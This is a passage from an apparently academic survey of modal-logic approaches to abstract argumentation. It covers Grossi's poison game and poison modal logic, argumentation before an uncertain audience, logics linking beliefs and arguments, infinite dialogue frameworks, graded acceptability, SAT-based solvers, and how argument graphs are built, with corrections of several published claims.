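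These games are short, but each move can be very hard to find. The dialogue for sceptical preferred acceptance has at most four moves once the players know which argument is at stake, but with n arguments the opponent has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible openings, or more than 10²⁹ for 100 arguments. In an ordinary dialogue game, the players put forward one argument at a time, so they never have more than n choices. The second-order game therefore specifies what has to be shown, and in what order, without making the right sets easier to find.

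Dvořák, Szeider and Woltran (2012), in *Abstract Argumentation via Monadic Second Order Logic*, also proposed second-order logic as a common language for the field, but without the modal operators. This can make computation faster, because by a theorem of Bruno Courcelle, any fixed formula of monadic second-order logic can be checked in linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth, which are graphs close to the shape of a tree. The exponential running time comes from densely interconnected attacks.

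### The poison game

Grossi and Rey looked for a modal language that can express the existence of admissible sets without quantifying over sets. They started from a game that Duchet and Meyniel had introduced in graph theory in 1993. The proponent starts by choosing any argument. The opponent then moves to one of its attackers and poisons it. The proponent must move to an attacker of that argument, but may not enter a poisoned one. Play continues in this way, and the opponent may move to any attacker, including one that is already poisoned. The opponent wins if the proponent has no legal move. Otherwise the proponent wins, even if the game never ends.

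Without d, the two graphs that total bisimulation failed to separate have different outcomes in this game. In the graph where s attacks itself, the proponent has to start at s. The opponent moves to s, its own attacker, and poisons it. The proponent could only move to s again, which is now forbidden, so the proponent loses. In the graph where a and b attack each other, the proponent starts at a, the opponent poisons b, and the proponent returns to a. The opponent can only go back to b, so the game never ends and the proponent wins.

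Duchet and Meyniel proved that in a finite graph the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the graph has a non-empty admissible set. If there is such a set X, the proponent starts in X and always replies from X. The opponent then visits only attackers of X. These lie outside X because X is conflict-free, so the opponent never poisons an argument that the proponent needs.

For the other direction, suppose the proponent has a winning strategy. If the opponent gets stuck, the proponent's last argument has no attackers, so it is admissible on its own. If the game goes on forever and the opponent keeps trying every available attack, the arguments the proponent keeps returning to form an admissible set. None of them can attack another, because the opponent would have moved to the attacker and poisoned it.

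A win does not show that the starting argument belongs to an admissible set. In the four-argument graph, the proponent can win from c, though c belongs to no admissible set. The opponent poisons a, the proponent moves to b, and the players then move back and forth between a and b. The proponent has defended c with b, although b attacks c, and no rule forbids this. The same happens if the opponent starts with b. Grossi and Rey point out that a similar game by Vreeswijk and Prakken, which argumentation theorists use, does test whether a given argument belongs to an admissible set.

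### A modal logic of poisoning

Poison modal logic adds one operator, ◆, and one special proposition letter, here written "poisoned". ◆φ is true at an argument if the opponent can move to one of its attackers and poison it so that φ is then true there. Its counterpart ■φ means that φ is true after every such move. The ordinary ◇ stands for a move by the proponent. At the start, no argument is poisoned.

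This is enough to tell the two small graphs apart. The formula ◆◇poisoned means that some attacker of the current argument attacks itself, because after the opponent poisons that attacker, it has a poisoned attacker, which can only be itself. The formula is true at s and false at a and b. More generally, the language can express that an attack cycle of a given length is reachable, which ordinary modal logic cannot do.

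Grossi and Rey describe the positions from which the proponent wins with an infinitely long formula:

■◇¬poisoned ∧ ■◇■◇¬poisoned ∧ …

Each part is meant to say that the proponent survives a certain number of rounds. As printed, the formula is too weak, because it requires only the proponent's last move in each part to avoid poison. Let v attack both w and itself, let u attack v, and let t attack u. From w, the opponent moves to v, the proponent has to go to u, and the opponent wins by moving to t, which has no attackers. Yet every part of the formula is true at w, since the proponent's earlier moves may go back to the poisoned v. The repair is to require a safe argument at every step:

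■◇¬poisoned ∧ ■◇(¬poisoned ∧ ■◇¬poisoned) ∧ …

With this change, a finite graph has a non-empty admissible set exactly when the formula is true at some argument. A finite part of the formula is enough for any one finite graph, because the game has only finitely many positions, but larger graphs can require longer parts. Grossi and Rey asked whether a least-fixpoint operator could replace the infinite list, as μ does for the grounded extension.

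They also defined a stricter kind of bisimulation, which compares the poisoned arguments as well as the current one and requires each poisoning move in one graph to have a matching move in the other. This was their answer to Grossi and Gabbay's open question of what kind of matching preserves credulous admissibility. The matching must also cover every argument in both graphs, a condition that Grossi and Rey omit. Otherwise one graph could contain an extra, unconnected argument without attackers, which is admissible on its own but cannot be reached from any other argument.

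General reasoning is much harder in this logic than in the logic with □ and U, for which a computer can always decide whether some graph makes a formula true. Grossi and Rey proved that no algorithm can do this for a version of poison modal logic with three pairs of ordinary and poison operators. For any finite set of coloured square tiles, they construct a formula that some model satisfies exactly when the tiles can cover an infinite grid with matching colours on touching edges. No algorithm can solve that tiling problem in general.

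For the version with a single pair of operators, they found a formula that is true only in infinite models. This version therefore lacks the finite model property, so a search through finite graphs can miss a model that exists. They suspected that it was also undecidable, and Zaffora Blando, Mierzewski and Areces (2020) proved this in *The Modal Logics of the Poison Game*.

Zaffora Blando and colleagues also showed that checking a formula of poison modal logic on a given model is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their construction shows that determining whether a winning strategy exists in the poison game is PSPACE-hard, presumably when the starting argument is fixed. If the proponent may choose where to start, the problem is in NP by Duchet and Meyniel's theorem, because a proposed non-empty admissible set can be checked quickly.

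Grossi and Rey ended by asking whether a variant of the game could capture sceptical admissibility, which they define as membership in all admissible sets. No argument meets this definition as written, because the empty set is always admissible. The question is interesting only for non-empty admissible sets or for preferred extensions, and the second-order game already answers it for preferred extensions.

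## What the approach offers AI systems that face conflicting claims

In the 2010 conference paper, Grossi named two practical uses for the modal view. One is verification, in which a developer writes down a property that an argumentation system should have and a model-checking program tests whether the system has it. The other is designing debate protocols for software agents, using the games of modal logic as a source of rules. Over the next eight years, Grossi and several co-authors extended the theory to agents that hold beliefs, argue before an audience they do not know, or never run out of arguments.

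### Arguing before an unknown audience

A debate protocol is of little use if the side that should win cannot. Grossi and van der Hoek treat an extension as a standard of proof for deciding whether the proponent has proved an argument. A game "implements" the standard if the proponent has a winning strategy for exactly the arguments that meet it. The game for the grounded extension does this when both players know the attack graph. In real disputes, the players often do not know the full graph. For example, a lawyer cannot be sure which evidence a judge will accept.

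To model this, Grossi and van der Hoek use several graphs over the same arguments and give each graph a probability. The probabilities can describe uncertainty about one listener's views, or the shares of an audience that hold different views. Suppose two politicians debate whether to cut taxes (a) or improve public services (b). If 70% of the public think the two arguments are compatible and the other 30% think that b attacks a, then a is in the grounded extension with probability 0.7, and b with probability 1.

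If the players learn which graph applies before they start, the protocol still works. The best expected payoff that the proponent can guarantee equals the probability that the argument is grounded. If they do not learn it, the two numbers can differ, as a courtroom example shows. The prosecutor argues that a witness saw the defendant leave the crime scene (a). The possible replies are that the witness is short-sighted (b), that the witness was wearing glasses (c), and that the scene was dark and the witness too far away (d). The lawyers expect one of three judges:

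| Judge | Probability | Attacks the judge accepts | Is a grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | d → a, c → b | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | b → a, c → b | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | b → a | No |

So a is grounded with probability 0.5. When the lawyers do not know the judge, they may make any attack that at least one judge would accept. Each judge ignores whatever follows an attack the judge rejects, and the prosecutor wins before every judge for whom the prosecutor had the last word. If the defence plays d, the prosecutor has no reply but loses only before judge 1, and so gets a payoff of 0.9. If it plays b, the prosecutor replies with c and loses only before judge 3, for a payoff of 0.6. The defence therefore plays b, and the prosecutor gets 0.6 instead of 0.5.

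The defence had a winning reply for judge 1 as well, but could make only one of the two attacks. Grossi and van der Hoek conjecture that the match would be restored if players could put forward several arguments at once. It is restored in this example, since the defence wins before judges 1 and 3 by playing b and d together.

Other researchers represent this kind of uncertainty without probabilities. *Formal Argumentation and Modal Logic* (Chesñevar, Dix and colleagues, 2025) describes incomplete argumentation frameworks, which mark some arguments and attacks as uncertain and consider every way of settling them. An argument can be acceptable in all the resulting graphs or only in some. This approach is simpler, but it cannot exclude particular combinations. For the three judges, who disagree about three attacks, it would produce eight graphs instead of three. A more general model in the same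 survey attaches an attack graph to each possible world, so it can represent any selection of graphs and also what one debater thinks the other knows.

### Beliefs that rest on arguments

An agent that weighs arguments usually also has beliefs about the world, and nothing so far connects the two. Grossi and van der Hoek, in *No Belief without Reason*, join them in one logic. Its formulas are true or false at a pair, consisting of a possible state of the world and an argument. The agent has a set of states it considers plausible and a set of arguments it endorses. In simplified notation, the main operators are:

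- Bφ: φ is true in every plausible state, with the argument kept fixed.
- ◇φ: φ is true of some attacker of the current argument, with the state kept fixed.
- Eφ: φ is true of some endorsed argument, with the state kept fixed.

Two further pairs of operators range over all states and all arguments. A special letter, here written "supports", is true at a pair when the argument supports the state. The principle in the paper's title is then

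B E supports

One principle is that, for every state an agent considers plausible, the agent endorses some argument that supports that state. For example, suppose the BBC forecasts sunshine in London and CNN forecasts rain, and the arguments based on these forecasts attack each other. An agent that believes it will be sunny satisfies the principle if it endorses the BBC argument, but not if it endorses only the CNN argument.

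The logic does not guarantee the principle, but a designer can add it as an axiom. The principle is fairly weak. It allows the endorsed arguments to attack one another, although a designer can use the language to require that the supporting arguments belong to, say, a stable extension. It also does not require an argument to favour the belief over its opposite, so an argument that supports sunny and rainy states alike would satisfy it. Grossi and van der Hoek deliberately put no constraints on "supports", so a designer who wants to exclude such arguments has to add a condition.

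The logic has a complete set of axioms, and a computer can decide whether a formula is satisfiable, even though some formulas are true only in infinite models. Grossi and van der Hoek found a formula that is valid exactly when the set of arguments an agent endorses defends all its members, but proved that no formula is valid exactly when the set is conflict-free. The operator E can express that some endorsed argument has a property, but no formula is guaranteed to pick out exactly the endorsed arguments. Adding a propositional letter reserved for them would solve the problem, because Grossi's usual formula for conflict-freeness would then apply.

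### Dialogues without a fixed supply of arguments

*Formal Analysis of Dialogues on Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, by Belardinelli, Grossi and Maudet, is the work closest to Grossi's first aim, verification. It allows infinitely many arguments because a designer often cannot say in advance how many the agents will have. Rapp (2018) replies in *Hybrid Logics for Arguments, Beliefs, and their Dynamics* that infinite structures are the exception in AI applications. Both can be right, since an infinite set is a convenient way to model a finite set of arguments with no known maximum size.

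In their model, a proponent and an opponent each have a private attack graph and take turns adding to a shared public graph. On each turn, a player either attacks an argument already in the public graph or passes. The attack must come from the player's own private graph, so players cannot invent attacks. Unlike in many dialogue games, they may attack any argument in the public graph, not just the most recent one.

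The specification language has two layers. One describes the public graph and has the same expressive power as modal logic with U and a separate attack operator for each agent. The other comes from alternating-time temporal logic, a standard logic of what agents can bring about. It adds statements that an agent has a strategy to make something true at the next step, always, or until something else happens. One can then write "the proponent can keep the set P admissible, whatever the opponent does". (The paper's formula for "the opponent can leave the proponent without a move" is too weak. It looks only at attacks the proponent has already made, so it is true after any opening move.)

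Suppose each argument tᵢ has two attackers, uᵢ and tᵢ₊₁, and nothing attacks any uᵢ. If the proponent starts with t₁, the opponent can play u₁ and win at once. If the opponent plays t₂ instead, the proponent can win with u₂. If both players keep choosing the next t, the dialogue never ends. A model checker would have to establish that the opponent can win without exploring all these dialogues.

No algorithm can check every data-driven system of this kind, and these dialogues usually fall outside the known decidable cases. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore look for a second system that behaves the same way and is easier to check, preferably a finite one. They define a dynamic bisimulation, which matches the public graphs of two systems so that every move in one has a corresponding move in the other, and they use it because matched systems satisfy the same formulas.

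Comparing only the underlying graphs would be much easier, but it is not enough. Two arguments that attack each other are bisimilar to an infinite chain in which each argument attacks the one before. Yet after two moves, every argument in the first system's public graph has an attacker, while the newest argument in the chain's public graph has none.

Belardinelli and colleagues state that comparing the underlying graphs is enough if the players may make any attack in their private graphs, the graphs have no cycles, and every argument has an attacker. They omit the proof for lack of space, and the claim is false. Let one system be an infinite chain in which u₁ attacks u₀, u₂ attacks u₁, and so on. Let the other have two separate infinite chains that both end in an attack on u₀. Both players know all the attacks. The underlying graphs are bisimilar and meet all three conditions. But in the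 second system, the players can attack u₀ from both chains and then answer only one of these attacks, so that one attacker of u₀ is itself attacked and the other is not. This cannot happen in the first system, where u₀ has only one attacker, and the specification language can express the difference.

Even a corrected version would not produce a finite system to check, because a finite graph in which every argument has an attacker must contain a cycle. The theorem about dynamic bisimulation still holds, and a developer can use it to transfer a result from one system to another, but finding a suitable finite system is a separate problem.

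### Counting attackers and defenders

The counterexample works because bisimulation doesn't count attackers, and their number can matter. Grossi and Modgil give the example of a suspect's presumed innocence. A case for guilt attacks the presumption, and an alibi attacks the case for guilt. If we add the argument that the suspect had no motive, the presumption seems better defended, but bisimulation treats the two situations as the same.

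Grossi and Modgil's definition uses two numbers, m and n. The arguments that a set S defends at grade mn are

d(S) = { x : fewer than m attackers of x have fewer than n attackers in S }

An argument is acceptable if at most m − 1 of its attackers face fewer than n counterarguments. Setting m = n = 1 gives Dung's definition. With m = 1 and n = 2, every attacker must face at least two counterarguments, so the presumption of innocence is acceptable only when both counterarguments are available.

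The definition also translates directly into modal logic. If ◇ₖφ means that at least k attackers satisfy φ, graded defence is ¬◇ₘ¬◇ₙφ. When m = n = 1, this is equivalent to the familiar □◇φ.

A third number, ℓ, relaxes conflict-freeness by requiring only that no member of the set have ℓ or more attackers inside it. Complete, grounded and preferred extensions then follow as in Dung's theory, and an argument that meets a stricter standard ranks above one that meets only a looser standard. The ranking uses only the graph, so it needs no weights or preferences. It can leave two arguments unranked relative to each other. For example, an argument with one unanswered attacker fails Dung's standard but passes with m = n = 2, while an argument with two attackers, each answered once, passes Dung's standard but fails with m = n = 2.

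Counting also treats every defender as separate support, so two wordings of the same alibi count as two defenders if the graph lists them separately. This is a serious risk when a program generates the arguments.

Some of the theory's results needed correction. Grossi and Modgil build a complete extension by starting with an admissible set and repeatedly adding what it defends. They state that this gives the smallest graded complete extension containing the starting set whenever ℓ ≥ m and n ≥ m. Tan, Zhu and Zhang (2020), in *More on extension-based semantics of argumentation*, show that this claim can fail, because the supporting lemma covers only ℓ = m.

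Adding an argument that an admissible set defends can create too much conflict within the set. Suppose a, b and c each attack the other two, all three attack d, ℓ = 3, and m = n = 2. The set {a, b, c} is admissible at these grades because each member has only two attackers in the set, and each of those attackers also has two attackers there. The set defends d for the same reason, since d's attackers are a, b and c. But if d were added, it would have three attackers in the set, which ℓ = 3 rules out.

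Tan and colleagues prove that the construction works when n ≥ ℓ ≥ m. Grossi and Modgil's original conditions are enough when the starting set is empty, so their construction of the graded grounded extension is still valid. Their claim that every graded stable extension is preferred is false in general but true if ℓ ≤ m or ℓ ≤ n. Dung's theory, in which all three numbers equal 1, meets all these conditions.

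### Solvers and the search for extensions

None of these papers reports an implemented system that uses Grossi's modal logics. Their evidence consists of theorems and small examples. The strongest alternative for computing which arguments to accept is to translate the graph into propositional logic and give the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Developers have compared argumentation solvers, many of them built on SAT solvers, at a regular international competition since 2015.

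For stable extensions, the translation gives each argument a letter that means "this argument is accepted". The robbery example from the first section (a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d) becomes:

- a ↔ ¬b
- b ↔ ¬a
- c ↔ (¬a ∧ ¬b)
- d ↔ ¬c

The only solutions are {a, d} and {b, d}, the two stable extensions. To check whether d belongs to at least one of them, the solver adds d to the list and looks for a solution. To check whether d belongs to all of them, it adds ¬d instead. Then c must be true, so a and b must both be false, which contradicts the first line. No solution exists, so every stable extension contains d.

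These four lines are Grossi's formula for stable sets, U(p ↔ □¬p), written out for each argument. So the modal account explains why the encoding is correct, but the speed comes from the solver. Grossi's polynomial-time check cannot replace the solver's search, because it only tests a set it is given.

Chesñevar and colleagues conclude that, for finite graphs, propositional languages are sufficient and modal operators for describing a single graph are "an overkill". They also note that, without quantifiers, the propositional formula for preferred extensions can be exponentially long. A solver can avoid writing it out by finding an admissible set, then repeatedly searching for a larger one until there is none. Another solution in the survey uses a modal operator that changes the truth values of propositional letters instead of following attacks.

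The objection is persuasive when a team only needs the accepted arguments of a known finite graph. Such a team has little reason to use Grossi's logics. The logics have more to offer when the question concerns all graphs or infinite ones, or when it combines attacks with beliefs or strategies. Even there, progress has been slow. Ten years after Belardinelli and colleagues' paper, Chesñevar and colleagues still list studying agents' argumentative abilities in strategic logics as future work.

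### Where the graph comes from

Solvers and modal logics both take a finished graph as input. Somebody first has to decide what the arguments are and which ones attack which, and Rapp calls extracting this from natural language "more of an art than a science". In Rapp's example, Alice, who lives on the island of Atlantis, comes across three news items. A scientific report predicts that the rising sea will flood the capital (a₁). The country's leader says that the Athenians invented the idea of sea-level rise to harm Atlantean industry (a₂). A new study finds that bloodletting cures colds (a₃).

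Rapp lets a₁ and a₂ attack each other and leaves a₃ unconnected. Nothing attacks a₃, so the grounded extension is {a₃} and Alice accepts only the claim about bloodletting. If the leader's statement attacked the report but the report did not attack it back, she would accept the leader's statement too. The calculation is correct in both cases, but Alice cannot tell from it whether an attack is missing or points the wrong way.

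Structured argumentation tries to solve this problem by keeping the premises and inferences inside the arguments. A theory such as ASPIC+ uses rules to build arguments from premises, and derives the attacks from the arguments' contents. For example, the case against the suspect contains one sub-argument about opportunity and another about motive. An alibi contradicts an assumption of the first, so the system can infer that the alibi attacks the whole case. In an abstract graph, somebody has to record that attack by hand. Structured theories can also compare the strength of two arguments before letting an attack succeed.

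Supporters of structured argumentation hold that premises, rules and preferences determine whether an attack is justified, and Dung's abstraction leaves these out. However, somebody has to supply them in a formal language. The structured and modal approaches can also work together, because a structured theory produces an attack graph that modal formulas can describe. Grossi and Modgil apply their graded theory to ASPIC+ in this way, and show that several arguments for the same conclusion can strengthen one another.

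Language models can make argument graphs less work to build by writing arguments for and against a claim and proposing the attacks between them. A formal semantics can then determine which arguments can be accepted. Its results are exact and repeatable, and a user who disputes one can trace it to particular attacks. The model's graph has no guarantee of being exact or repeatable. The model may overlook an objection, as in the bloodletting case, or list one argument twice in different words.

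A solver will usually finish quickly on a graph of a few dozen arguments, so the harder task is getting the graph right. Solving can also be hard when a graph is large and has many interlocking attacks. People could use Grossi's language to catch some errors in a graph before relying on it. In Alice's graph, the formula □⊥ ("this argument has no attackers") is true only at the bloodletting study, so a person could examine that study before the system accepts it.
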